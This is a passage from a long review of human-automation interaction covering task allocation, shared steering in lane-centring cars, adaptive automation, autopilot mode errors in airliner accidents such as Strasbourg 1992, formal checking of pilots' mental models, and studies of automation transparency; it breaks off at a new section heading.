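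In the mostly manual version of the Los Angeles model, the pilot keeps track of progress along the route and directs the aircraft to the next point. When the flight computer takes over these two tasks, the pilot gets four others: entering changes in the computer, monitoring its progress along the route, confirming which point it is heading for and monitoring the distance to that point. A designer who counted only the two tasks removed would expect the job to get simpler.

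The main defence of allocation methods is that somebody has to divide the work, whether or not they use a method. Feigh and Pritchett warn that if designers leave this until late, a company that has already paid for the technology may decide that a redesign costs too much, and try to make up for a poor division with procedures and training.

Defenders of the Fitts list can also stop treating people and machines as rivals for each task. Inagaki reports that Thomas Sheridan wanted to drop the comparison but keep the facts about what each does well, since people and machines can complement each other. Roth, Sushereba and Militello reviewed methods that help designers weigh considerations beyond the Fitts list and levels of automation. But according to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods still allocate tasks mainly by comparing abilities.

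Dekker and Woods's argument succeeds against methods that treat tasks as interchangeable parts, but it is weaker against a method that adds the coordination tasks and counts them, as the Georgia Tech model does. Still, a model includes only the coordination its makers have thought of, so it cannot predict the new routines people will invent once they have the machine. Designers have to watch people use a working version to discover these routines.

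### Sharing control of one task

A person and a machine can also work on the same task at the same time, which engineers call sharing control. Inagaki distinguishes three forms. In extension, one adds to what the other can do, as power steering adds to a driver's strength. In relief, the machine reduces the person's effort, as when a lane-keeping system helps to turn the wheel. In partitioning, the two do complementary parts of the task, as when a driver steers while the car controls its speed.

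Lane-centring systems, which steer a car along the middle of its lane, differ in whether they let the driver share the steering. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied four of them for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. When the driver steered within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car. The driver then had to switch Autopilot back on. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

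The researchers surveyed 1,260 US owners who regularly used one of these systems, about 315 for each make. Participants watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of a lane to the other, and said how their system would respond. They then watched their own make of car drive along an empty road, pass a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, and pass the same truck after it had been weaving in and out of its lane. For each situation they said whether they would steer to one side and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

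Most owners in every group believed that their system stayed on while they steered, but the Tesla and GM systems did not. Many were also wrong about when they could take their hands off the wheel. For instance, 59 percent of GM owners thought their system was not designed for long periods of hands-free driving, although it was.

But the owners' stated intentions did differ with the design. When passing the weaving truck, 44 percent of Ford owners and 41 percent of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 33 percent of both Tesla and GM owners. After adjusting for what people said they would do without the system, owners of the sharing systems were 29 percent more likely to say they would steer (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 46). The figure was 26 percent for the steady truck and 36 percent for the empty road.

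Owners of sharing systems were also 40 percent less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel when passing the steady truck, and 48 percent less likely when it had been weaving. There was no clear difference on the empty road. The absolute differences were small because few people in any group planned to pass the truck with no hands on the wheel. For the weaving truck, 9 percent of Tesla owners, 11 percent of GM owners, 7 percent of Ford owners and 3 percent of Nissan owners planned to do so.

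In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggested that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. This would explain how a design can affect people's willingness to act without improving their understanding of it. However, the survey recorded intentions rather than actual driving. People also chose their own cars, and those who like to stay involved may prefer certain makes. The researchers accounted for habitual hands-free driving and for how people said they would steer without the system, but they could not remove every such difference.

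One argument for lane-centring that switches off is that it avoids confusion about who is steering. But most Tesla and GM owners in the survey did not know that their systems switched off, which counts against this argument. The survey doesn't show that shared steering is easier to understand either, since Ford and Nissan owners may have been right only because their systems happened to work the way most people assume.

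### Trading control and deciding when to switch

When a person and a machine take turns at a task, engineers call this trading control. Inagaki describes airline pilots who steer and control the altitude themselves at take-off, hand the altitude over to the machine during the climb, let it do both jobs while cruising, and take one back for the descent. A permanent division would rule this out, because each job would belong to either the pilot or the machine for the whole flight.

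Trading control between a person and a machine requires rules about when it switches and who decides. The person changes the division of work in adaptable automation, while the machine changes it in adaptive automation, for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded and returning it when things are quiet. The idea of adaptive automation came from a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974, whose researchers had found that a pilot and a computer could choose courses of action that were each reasonable but conflicted.

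An adaptive system may change the division of work in response to an event, a fall in the operator's performance, the number of tasks waiting, or bodily signs of workload such as brain activity. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments with adaptive or adaptable automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, such automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations, improved task performance by about 0.35, and improved measures of safety, such as the handling of failures, by about 0.30. Some of the benefit may come from having automation at all, rather than from changing the division of work, because some of the comparisons were with manual work.

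Systems that responded to the operator's state did best, and those that responded to performance did worst. A system that takes over after a mistake can seem like a reprimand, and in some experiments such systems increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. People may also prefer to correct a small error themselves.

Letting the person decide avoids this problem but adds work. In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students who supervised several uncrewed vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation themselves than when it changed with their performance, but their workload was higher. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, argued that neither approach is enough by itself and proposed that operator and system choose together. Students who moved a simulated robot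 arm this way generally performed better and had a lower workload than with the alternatives. They still preferred changes they had ordered themselves, partly because changes triggered by their performance sometimes confused them.

### Does changing the division improve understanding?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned a review of this research because new reactor designs rely on more automation and fewer staff. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) concluded in the review that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They used "adaptive automation" broadly, to include changes that operators order themselves.

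The evidence that adaptive automation improves understanding is thin, and seems to come mainly from one experiment that did not use it. Ryser (2003) trained operators on a simulated methanol plant. One group practised mainly with manual control, another mainly with high automation, and a third with a level of automation that varied between trials. The third group understood the role of the automation best. But the level never changed during a trial, so the result supports varied training more than it supports a machine that changes the division of work while people are working.

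The effects on situation awareness were inconsistent. O'Hara and Higgins also noted that in many experiments, researchers did not specify whether they had measured awareness of the overall situation or of what the automation was doing. An operator relieved of some work might become more aware of the plant while losing track of the automation.

The review found only one direct test of failure detection. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) asked people who were not professional pilots to fly a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. Some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for a while before the system took over again, and they later detected about 66 percent more of the automation's failures. This is a substantial benefit, but in one version of the experiment the change to manual monitoring followed a fixed schedule, regardless of how the person was doing.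 The benefit may have come from the period of manual work, which a schedule could provide without any adaptive system.

Most of the experiments in the review used students and simple desktop simulations. Several compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they could not separate the effect of changing the division of work from the effect of having help from automation. O'Hara and Higgins said researchers still needed to confirm the findings with professional operators in real settings.

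### Keeping track of who is doing what

Each change in the division also gives the person something new to notice and remember. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had students switch between playing the video game Tetris unaided and playing with an automated projection of where each falling block would land. Switching in either direction disrupted their play. The switches followed a schedule, so some may have come at bad moments. But in simulated missions with an uncrewed ground vehicle, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that switching hurt students' performance when they were busiest, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to step in.

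People can also misunderstand their new role. O'Hara and Higgins warn of mistakes that resemble mode errors, in which operators act as if an earlier division of work still applied. Two people on a team can clear up this confusion by asking each other, but an operator may wait for a machine to deal with a problem it has just handed back. Jessica Johnson found warnings of this in several experiments, along with evidence that people trusted adaptive systems more when the display showed who was in control or why control had changed.

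Designers can make the division of work change less often. If a system takes over whenever workload passes a threshold, and workload hovers near that threshold, control may pass back and forth every few seconds. Taylor and colleagues (2013) suggested a short delay, so that the system responds only to a lasting change in workload. Another approach is to agree on a small set of divisions in advance and let the operator call for one by name, as a sports team calls a play. This is somewhat less flexible, but people have fewer divisions to learn.

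O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance on how many ways of dividing the work operators can tell apart, or on how long each should last before the next change. They noted that some flight management systems already have so many that pilots struggle to understand which jobs are theirs in each.

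## Modes, hidden states and checking an interface against its user

A Boeing 737-300 pilot has at least five ways to make the automation change altitude. A pilot who loses track of which mode is active can make a mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the active one.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, note that researchers first studied mode errors on simple devices such as word processors. These devices changed mode only when the user acted, so people usually noticed a mistake quickly. Aircraft automation can also change mode by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or the pilot has requested an unsafe rate of climb. Sarter and Woods use the term mode awareness for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

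In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore, India, after entering a mode called open descent. In this mode, the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose up or down, and the aircraft ignores any altitude limits in its programmed route. Pilots can select it by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude they chose earlier, choosing a lower one activates open descent without the pull. Sarter and Woods believe that the pilot activated the mode this way without realising how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

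### The descent into Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg, France, in darkness and cloud. It should have descended at about 800 feet a minute, but it descended at 3,300 and hit a mountain. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) lists 87 deaths. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320.

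Pilots of that aircraft could set a descent as either a vertical speed or an angle, and both settings appeared in the same small window. The digits 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute in vertical speed mode and, with a decimal point, 3.3 degrees in angle mode. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet a minute, close to what the crew needed. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute at the same speed is an angle of nearly 13 degrees.

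Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* presents it as fact that the crew confused the modes and entered an angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but the investigators wrote in *Direct Causes of the Accident* that they could not establish the reason for the fast descent with any certainty. They considered it "quite probable" that the pilots had either confused the modes or set the wrong number, but did not say which was likelier. They thought a fault in the autopilot's control panel very improbable.

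The Commission of Investigation also asked why neither pilot noticed the wrong setting. The aircraft was descending at four times the correct rate, its nose was unusually low and it was gaining speed. But the controller's guidance had not lined it up with the approach path, so the pilots suddenly had a lot to do. Both concentrated on steering and preparing for landing, and left the descent to the autopilot. The investigators judged that the display suited normal flight but could not alert a busy crew to a wrong setting. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system.

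### What 20 airline pilots knew about their modes

Accidents cannot show how common such gaps in understanding are. Sarter and Woods therefore collected problems from a survey of airline pilots and from watching pilots train on automated aircraft. They used these problems to design a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and the experimenters asked questions when the pilots were not busy.

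Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. When the experimenters asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 pilots failed to mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles towards take-off power, so they move forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Three of the 16 could explain this but had not applied it, an example of what psychologists call inert knowledge. Of the four who did mention disconnecting the autothrottle, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

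The pilots also had trouble predicting what the automation would do. Only five expected both of the main mode indications that appear during take-off, and only five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.

The pilots also made mistakes in the flying itself. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would fly to it. Eight of the 20 selected the approach mode without first lowering the target altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. When the radio signal that guides the final descent failed, its indicators disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display.

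Experienced pilots understood some of this better. Nine of the 14 could say what the automation does if a pilot selects an excessive rate of climb, while none of the trainees could. But Sarter and Woods thought that even experienced pilots overestimated their understanding. One pilot commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly using only a few familiar modes, and ordinary flights rarely expose what they don't know.

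The pilots were a small group of volunteers. They were only asked about the abandoned take-off, so this tested their knowledge rather than what they would do when the throttles started to move. The failures to activate a mode are better evidence of how pilots act, because they happened while the pilots were flying the simulator.

### More capable automation on the Airbus A320

The 737-300 was an early design, and newer automation might have solved these problems. To test this, Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, had pilots fly complete missions in a simulator of the A320, one of the most highly automated airliners at the time. They had already collected accounts of automation surprises from A320 pilots and asked those pilots how they monitored the aircraft.

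Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and there were more situations in which pilots could step in late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more. They had predicted in earlier work that as devices went from waiting for instructions to carrying out long sequences of actions alone, a person who had lost track of the mode could do harm by failing to act, rather than by taking a wrong action. A later example is the autothrottle's failure to maintain speed before the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214.

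### Comparing the machine with what its user believes

A simulator study can reveal only the surprises that occur in its scenarios. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), by Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion, describes a way to search for surprises systematically before anyone uses the machine.

Their method represents the machine as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The events include the user's actions and changes the machine makes by itself. A second state machine represents what the user believes about the machine, based on training and the display. The analyst also specifies the task by listing the differences between states that the user needs to know about. For example, a pilot climbing to an assigned altitude needs to know whether the aircraft will level off there or keep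 climbing.

The analyst then runs the two models together. Both start in matching states, and each event moves both of them. The analyst records every pair of states that they can reach and stops when no new pairs appear. Degani and Heymann looked for three kinds of problem:

- In an error state, the user's model and the machine disagree about something that matters for the task, such as whether the aircraft will level off.
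- In a restricting state, the user can make the machine do something but does not know it. Seven pilots in the 737 study knew no way to leave the approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to its guidance signals, although there were three.
- In an augmenting state, the user expects an action to work when it will not. Six pilots thought they could leave the approach mode by pressing its button again.

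### The altitude that the autopilot did not capture

Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, described an MD-88 simulator flight that illustrates an error state. The captain set a target altitude of 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to level off there. An armed autopilot normally switches to a capture mode near the target. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains that this mode activates automatically and eases the aircraft from a climb into level flight.

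At about 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that made the autopilot climb at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to capture mode, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, an outline of the incident, the captain wanted to level off less abruptly and was already reaching for the wheel when the mode changed. Turning the wheel cancelled the capture, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," although the capture had armed before the captain cancelled it.

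A simplified model of this part of the autopilot needs five states. The model starts after the pilot has set the target and ends when the aircraft levels off or climbs past the target.

| Current state | Pilot turns the vertical speed wheel | Pilot presses the airspeed button | Aircraft gets near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, armed | No change | Airspeed, armed | Capture |
| Airspeed, armed | Vertical speed, armed | No change | Capture |
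| Capture | Vertical speed, unarmed | Airspeed, unarmed | Already near |
| Vertical speed, unarmed | No change | Airspeed, unarmed | No change |
| Airspeed, unarmed | Vertical speed, unarmed | No change | No change |

Suppose the pilot has a simpler model, in which an aircraft with a target altitude will level off there however the pilot adjusts the climb. When the two models are run together, they match while the autopilot is armed and still match when it changes to capture. If the pilot then turns the wheel, the pilot's model still predicts that the aircraft will level off, but the machine is now in vertical speed mode and unarmed, so the aircraft will keep climbing. This mismatch is an error state, and the events leading to it are the ones in Palmer's account.

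A person can find the problem in this example by reading the table, but real autopilots have far too many combinations of states for that. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby instead used a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows. It found the altitude problem when given the MD-88 autopilot and a plausible mental model for a pilot. Rushby proposed taking the user's model from training materials or human factors experts, and using the sequences the program finds to decide where to change the design, training or procedures.

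### Finding the least a pilot needs to know

Finding an error state shows that the pilot's model is too simple, but not how much detail to add. A pilot who memorised all five states would never be wrong, but a real autopilot has too many to memorise. Heymann and Degani therefore developed a way to reduce the machine's model to the smallest one that is still safe for the task. In its basic form, it has three steps:

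1. Group together all the states that the task allows the user to treat alike.
2. Look for an event that takes some states in a group to one group and other states in it to a different group. If there is one, split the group accordingly.
3. Repeat the second step until no group needs splitting.

For the climb, the task requires distinguishing states in which the aircraft will level off from those in which it will not. The first step therefore groups the two armed states with capture and puts the two unarmed states in a second group.

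The second step tests each event. Turning the wheel leaves an armed autopilot armed but moves an autopilot in capture to an unarmed state, so capture must have its own group. In the next round, the wheel and the airspeed button both leave an armed autopilot armed, and getting near the target moves it to capture. Nothing in the model arms an unarmed autopilot. No event splits a group further, so the procedure stops with three groups: armed, capture and unarmed.

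A pilot who knows the current group and the event can always work out the next group, because each event takes every state in a group to the same next group. Merging any of the three groups would bring back the error. So the display has to distinguish armed, capture and unarmed, and instructors have to teach that turning the wheel or pressing the airspeed button cancels a capture. For this task, the pilot does not need to know whether the autopilot is controlling vertical speed or airspeed. The published procedure also allows overlapping groups, which can give an even smaller model, and sometimes several equally small ones.

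A designer can use the same procedure to test a change to the machine. Suppose that turning the wheel or pressing the button during capture left the target altitude armed. Capture would no longer need its own group, and the pilot's original, simpler model would be correct. This would remove a distinction that pilots otherwise have to learn and displays have to show. The designer would still have to decide what the autopilot should do if the pilot asked for a climb too steep to stop in time.

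### What the check cannot find

The method requires a finite model, but altitude and speed can take any value, so Rushby leaves out most of the detail. To study the capture problem, an analyst can model only whether the aircraft is near its target altitude. This works when the analyst knows which details matter. A model of the A320 that left out the 200-foot rule would not reveal the problem at Bangalore. Rushby therefore treats the method as a search for faults and does not claim that a design is safe because the search finds none.

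Analysts cannot observe a pilot's mental model directly either. A model based on the training manual describes a pilot who learned and remembers everything in it, which does not describe the pilots in the 737 study well. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the task. If the pilot also needed to know whether the autopilot was holding a constant airspeed, the two armed states would start in different groups, and the display would have to distinguish them.

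The most serious limitation is that the method ignores attention. By its standard, the MD-88's display was adequate for this task. One window showed that the altitude was armed, then went blank when capture began. Another showed the capture mode, then the vertical speed mode that replaced it. A pilot who read both windows could always tell the three groups apart. But the captain had a tenth of a second to notice the change to capture, and afterwards the only sign that the autopilot was unarmed was an empty window. The 737 pilots who overlooked the missing guidance indicators had a similar problem. At Strasbourg, too, the panel showed which mode was active.

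The check can therefore show that a display lacks information the pilot needs, but not that the pilot will notice information that is there. The mode display on at least one airliner fails the check. It shows the same labels whether the aircraft will level off at the assigned altitude or is flying away from it, so pilots have to work out which from other instruments.

### Later tools and recent work

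Researchers have since applied formal checking to many other systems. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews work that uses it to prove that a model of a system and its user has a desired property, or to find a sequence of events that violates that property. For medical devices, researchers have translated draft requirements from the US Food and Drug Administration into logic and checked a model of a commercial device against them. Others have added likely user errors to their task models, because a design that is safe when people follow the procedure may be unsafe when they skip a step.

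Formal models can also help explain accidents. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues used them to study two crashes in which crews could not overcome an automatic system called MCAS. Boeing designed MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like the previous version of the aircraft, and before the first crash the pilots' manual did not describe it. A user model based on that manual would therefore have left out MCAS, and comparing that model with a complete model of the machine would have exposed the omission.

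All these methods depend on someone writing down what the user believes or does. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) instead have a computer work out a model of the user from a simulated driver built on ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act. A learning algorithm gives the simulated driver many sequences of inputs, records the responses and builds a small state machine that reproduces them. It then tests the state machine with random sequences and corrects it whenever its responses differ from the simulated driver's.

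Their next step treats driving as a game between the automation and the driver. A program searches for a strategy that lets the automation avoid every unsafe state, whatever the modelled driver does. If no such strategy exists, the designers can give the automation more control over the car or learn a more detailed model of the driver. This approach calculates how much the machine must detect about the user, unlike Degani and Heymann's, which calculated how much the user must know about the machine. For instance, a car may only need to sound an alert if it detects a driver's inattention early, but may have to brake if it detects it late.

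Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested the approach only on a simplified driving scenario. The safety guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the learned model, which is a rough copy of a simulated driver. The researchers propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the model, but had not yet done this for their driving scenario.

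## Showing what the automation is doing, why, and what comes next

In 1990 the psychologist Donald Norman argued that the trouble with automation came from poor feedback, not from too much automation. He compared a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. In both cases the captain is no longer flying. If an engine slowly loses power and the aircraft keeps pulling to one side, a first officer who has to correct more and more strongly will probably mention it. An autopilot makes the same corrections silently until it reaches its limit, and the captain may first learn of the problem when the aircraft rolls.

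If Norman was right, designers can reduce the lumberjack effect without automating less. Automation that keeps its operator informed might do the routine work just as well and still leave the operator ready to take over. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this possibility a "free lunch". Researchers can test it by keeping the automation the same and changing only what the display shows.

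Displaying the current settings may not be enough. At Strasbourg, the crew missed the active mode even though the panel showed it. Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods, as summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues, argued that displays should show changes in the automation's state, so that operators can anticipate what comes next and quickly recognise an abnormal pattern.

Such displays are usually called "transparent", which can mislead because engineers who build remote-controlled robots use the word for nearly the opposite quality. They call a robot transparent when it is so unobtrusive that the operator seems to be handling the distant objects directly.

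### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used model of what to display. It has three levels, which follow Endsley's division of situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. A level 1 display shows the automation's goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasons, and level 3 adds the outcomes the automation predicts and how uncertain they are.

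A task from the University of Western Australia shows what this looks like on a screen. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, in which the participant sends one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. A map shows each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower numbers are better. Another window shows the percentage weight of each factor in this mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, change its numbers.

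An aid called the Recommender uses all this information to label its recommended vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B.

| Level | What the display should convey | What the vehicle screen adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed actions | The recommended vehicle, and a table with taller rows for the qualities that count more |
| 2 | Reasons | A label of "better" or "poorer" for each vehicle on each quality, and bars showing the final scores |
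| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | A symbol for each hazard the aid has counted, and the amount it added or subtracted |

Suppose travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. The first vehicle needs 44 minutes, including 14 for a storm on its route, and the second needs 42. But the aid adds only 10 minutes for the storm, so it calculates 40 minutes for the first vehicle and recommends it. At level 1, the participant has to work out both times from the map to discover the mistake. At level 2, the screen shows the 40-minute total, which looks plausible unless the participant does the sum. At level 3, the screen also shows the 10 minutes added for the storm, which the participant can compare directly with the 14 on the map. If the aid had left out the storm completely, the storm's symbol would be missing from the bar.

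The screen fits the model only loosely. The hazard adjustments explain the recommendation as much as they predict an outcome, and the screen does not show how uncertain those adjustments are. The aid also takes no action, so the participant never has to predict what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that experimenters have interpreted the levels differently, which makes it hard to compare level 3 displays across experiments.

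For automation that acts, they sketch a display for a ship that steers itself around other vessels. It would box and identify each object the system has detected, mark those the ship might hit, and highlight the best of the possible courses. A navigator could then see whether a strange course came from a missed vessel, a misidentified one or a poor choice among the alternatives.

Adella Bhaskara, who reviewed the research for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome.

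### Does transparency help on average?

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,714 articles and kept 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. About half were military. The results depended on what the participants had to do:

- In six experiments, they responded to proposals such as a recommended vehicle or landing site. Transparency generally helped them use correct proposals and reject wrong ones, with no increase in workload.
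- In five, they supervised automation and could step in. The results for awareness, workload and performance were moderately favourable.
- In six, they only watched. There was no clear pattern, and people with nothing to do have little performance to measure.

Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, which either improved or stayed the same. In one of them, it improved on SAGAT but not in participants' self-ratings. In another experiment, airline pilots assessed an automated planner's proposals for diverting aircraft, and they checked the proposals less when the display was more transparent. This could mean that they worked more efficiently because the display already gave them the information they needed, or that they felt reassured and became complacent.

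The review describes the direction of the results but doesn't estimate an average effect size. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) estimated the size of transparency's effects in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that the meta-analysis found a large benefit for the accuracy of person and machine together and a medium benefit for speed. Transparency also increased situation awareness and people's dependence on the automation.

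A third synthesis was less encouraging. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments and grouped the comparisons by how many types of information the more transparent display added. One analysis combined ten experiments, apparently those whose displays differed by a single type. Rajabiyazdi reports in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these ten do not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance on average.

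The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. One did not establish an average gain, but this doesn't show that there is none, because ten experiments can easily miss a real benefit. Sargent and colleagues had many more studies (81, by Rajabiyazdi's count).

They also combined a wider range of transparency methods, including showing the raw data behind the advice, giving the automation's confidence in it, and explaining the algorithm beforehand. These methods need not work equally well. Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which people did worse at detecting cancer after learning how accurate their AI aid was, because they relied on it too much. Both that result and an improvement from a good diagram may be counted as effects of transparency.

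When effects vary this much, even a well-established average gives a designer limited guidance. If transparency improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, and the true effects of different displays varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.4, about one display in six would make performance worse. Rajabiyazdi tried to find out where transparency helps and harms, but eight of the ten experiments fell into the same group when sorted by participants' skill.

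Both meta-analyses could also be too favourable if researchers tend to publish successes. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the experiments, and found that many papers did not report their results in a usable form.

The finding about dependence raises a different problem, because if transparency makes people follow a good aid more often, their accuracy will improve whether or not they understand the aid better.

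### When agreement looks like understanding

Suppose an aid chooses between two options and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A participant accepts 80 percent of its advice at random, without looking at the reasons. On average, they accept 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Since there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, so 68 decisions are correct.

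Now a new display makes the aid look more convincing, and the participant accepts 90 percent of its advice, still at random. That gives 72 correct acceptances and 2 correct rejections, or 74 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen by six percentage points, although the participant understands the aid no better and catches half as many of its mistakes.

| How the participant decides | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
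|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% at random | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Accepts 90% at random | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Checks, and catches half the mistakes | 80% | 50% | 74% |

The participant who checks the advice gets the same total as the one who accepts 90 percent of it at random, so readers can't tell them apart if researchers report only the total. If the aid is right with probability r and a person accepts a share a of its advice at random, the share of correct decisions is ra + (1 − r)(1 − a). Each extra percentage point of agreement adds 2r − 1 percentage points of accuracy, so agreeing more often, even at random, helps more when the aid is more reliable. The gain is 0.6 points for this aid and 0.8 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time.

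Researchers therefore report both the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that they reject. A low hit rate indicates disuse, and a low correct rejection rate indicates misuse.

They also calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and bias, which measures how inclined people are to accept advice whether or not it is correct. Sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong advice accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The two random participants score zero because they accept correct and wrong advice equally often, while the one who checks scores 0.84.

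The separate rates are still needed alongside sensitivity. If the participant who checks starts accepting 90 percent of the correct advice and still catches half the mistakes, sensitivity rises to 1.28. This person is now better at recognising good advice but no more likely to stop the aid from causing an accident.

An experiment by Pharmer and colleagues shows how little a single rate of agreement can reveal. Students learned which factors an aid considered when recommending turns, then used it to steer a simulated ship. They followed its turn advice more often than students in an earlier experiment, whose aid had ignored the navigation rules. But they hardly distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, following 72 percent of the former and 68 percent of the latter. They still did better on the wrong advice than the earlier students, who had followed 85 percent of it. The researchers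 had changed both the aid and the explanation, so either could have made the difference.

### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

The Western Australian experiments are useful because they report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with a level 1 display and 100 with a display that covered all three levels. The aid was right 75 percent of the time. With the fuller display, students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and their bias towards agreeing with the aid increased. Telling some students the aid's level of confidence made no overall difference.

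The display improved these students' sensitivity, which means it helped them tell good advice from bad. The improvement came from recognising when the aid was right. If they had simply agreed more often at random, their correct rejection rate would have fallen, and it did not.

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency could correct for how people respond to a good or a poor aid. Their 193 participants worked with an aid that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions, and with a display that covered either the first two levels or all three. They also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, because the aid could miscalculate and still recommend the right vehicle. A hit required both choosing the right plan and judging the information correctly, so hits partly measured whether people knew why the advice was sound.

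Participants scored fewer hits with the unreliable aid when the display was less transparent, but reliability made no clear difference when the display was more transparent. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had removed the disuse that an unreliable aid causes. Their strict definition of a hit leaves some doubt, because it also excluded cases where a participant accepted the right plan but misjudged the information.

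The fuller display did not help people catch the more reliable aid's rare mistakes. Participants with the fuller display rejected 76 percent of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65 percent from the more reliable one. Those with the simpler display rejected about the same share of the more reliable aid's wrong advice, 67 percent. The researchers suspected that people had looked less closely at the details once they trusted the aid. They did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether participants had ignored the details or had read them without taking them in, as some students seem to have done in the life-support experiment.

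### Letting people choose how much to see

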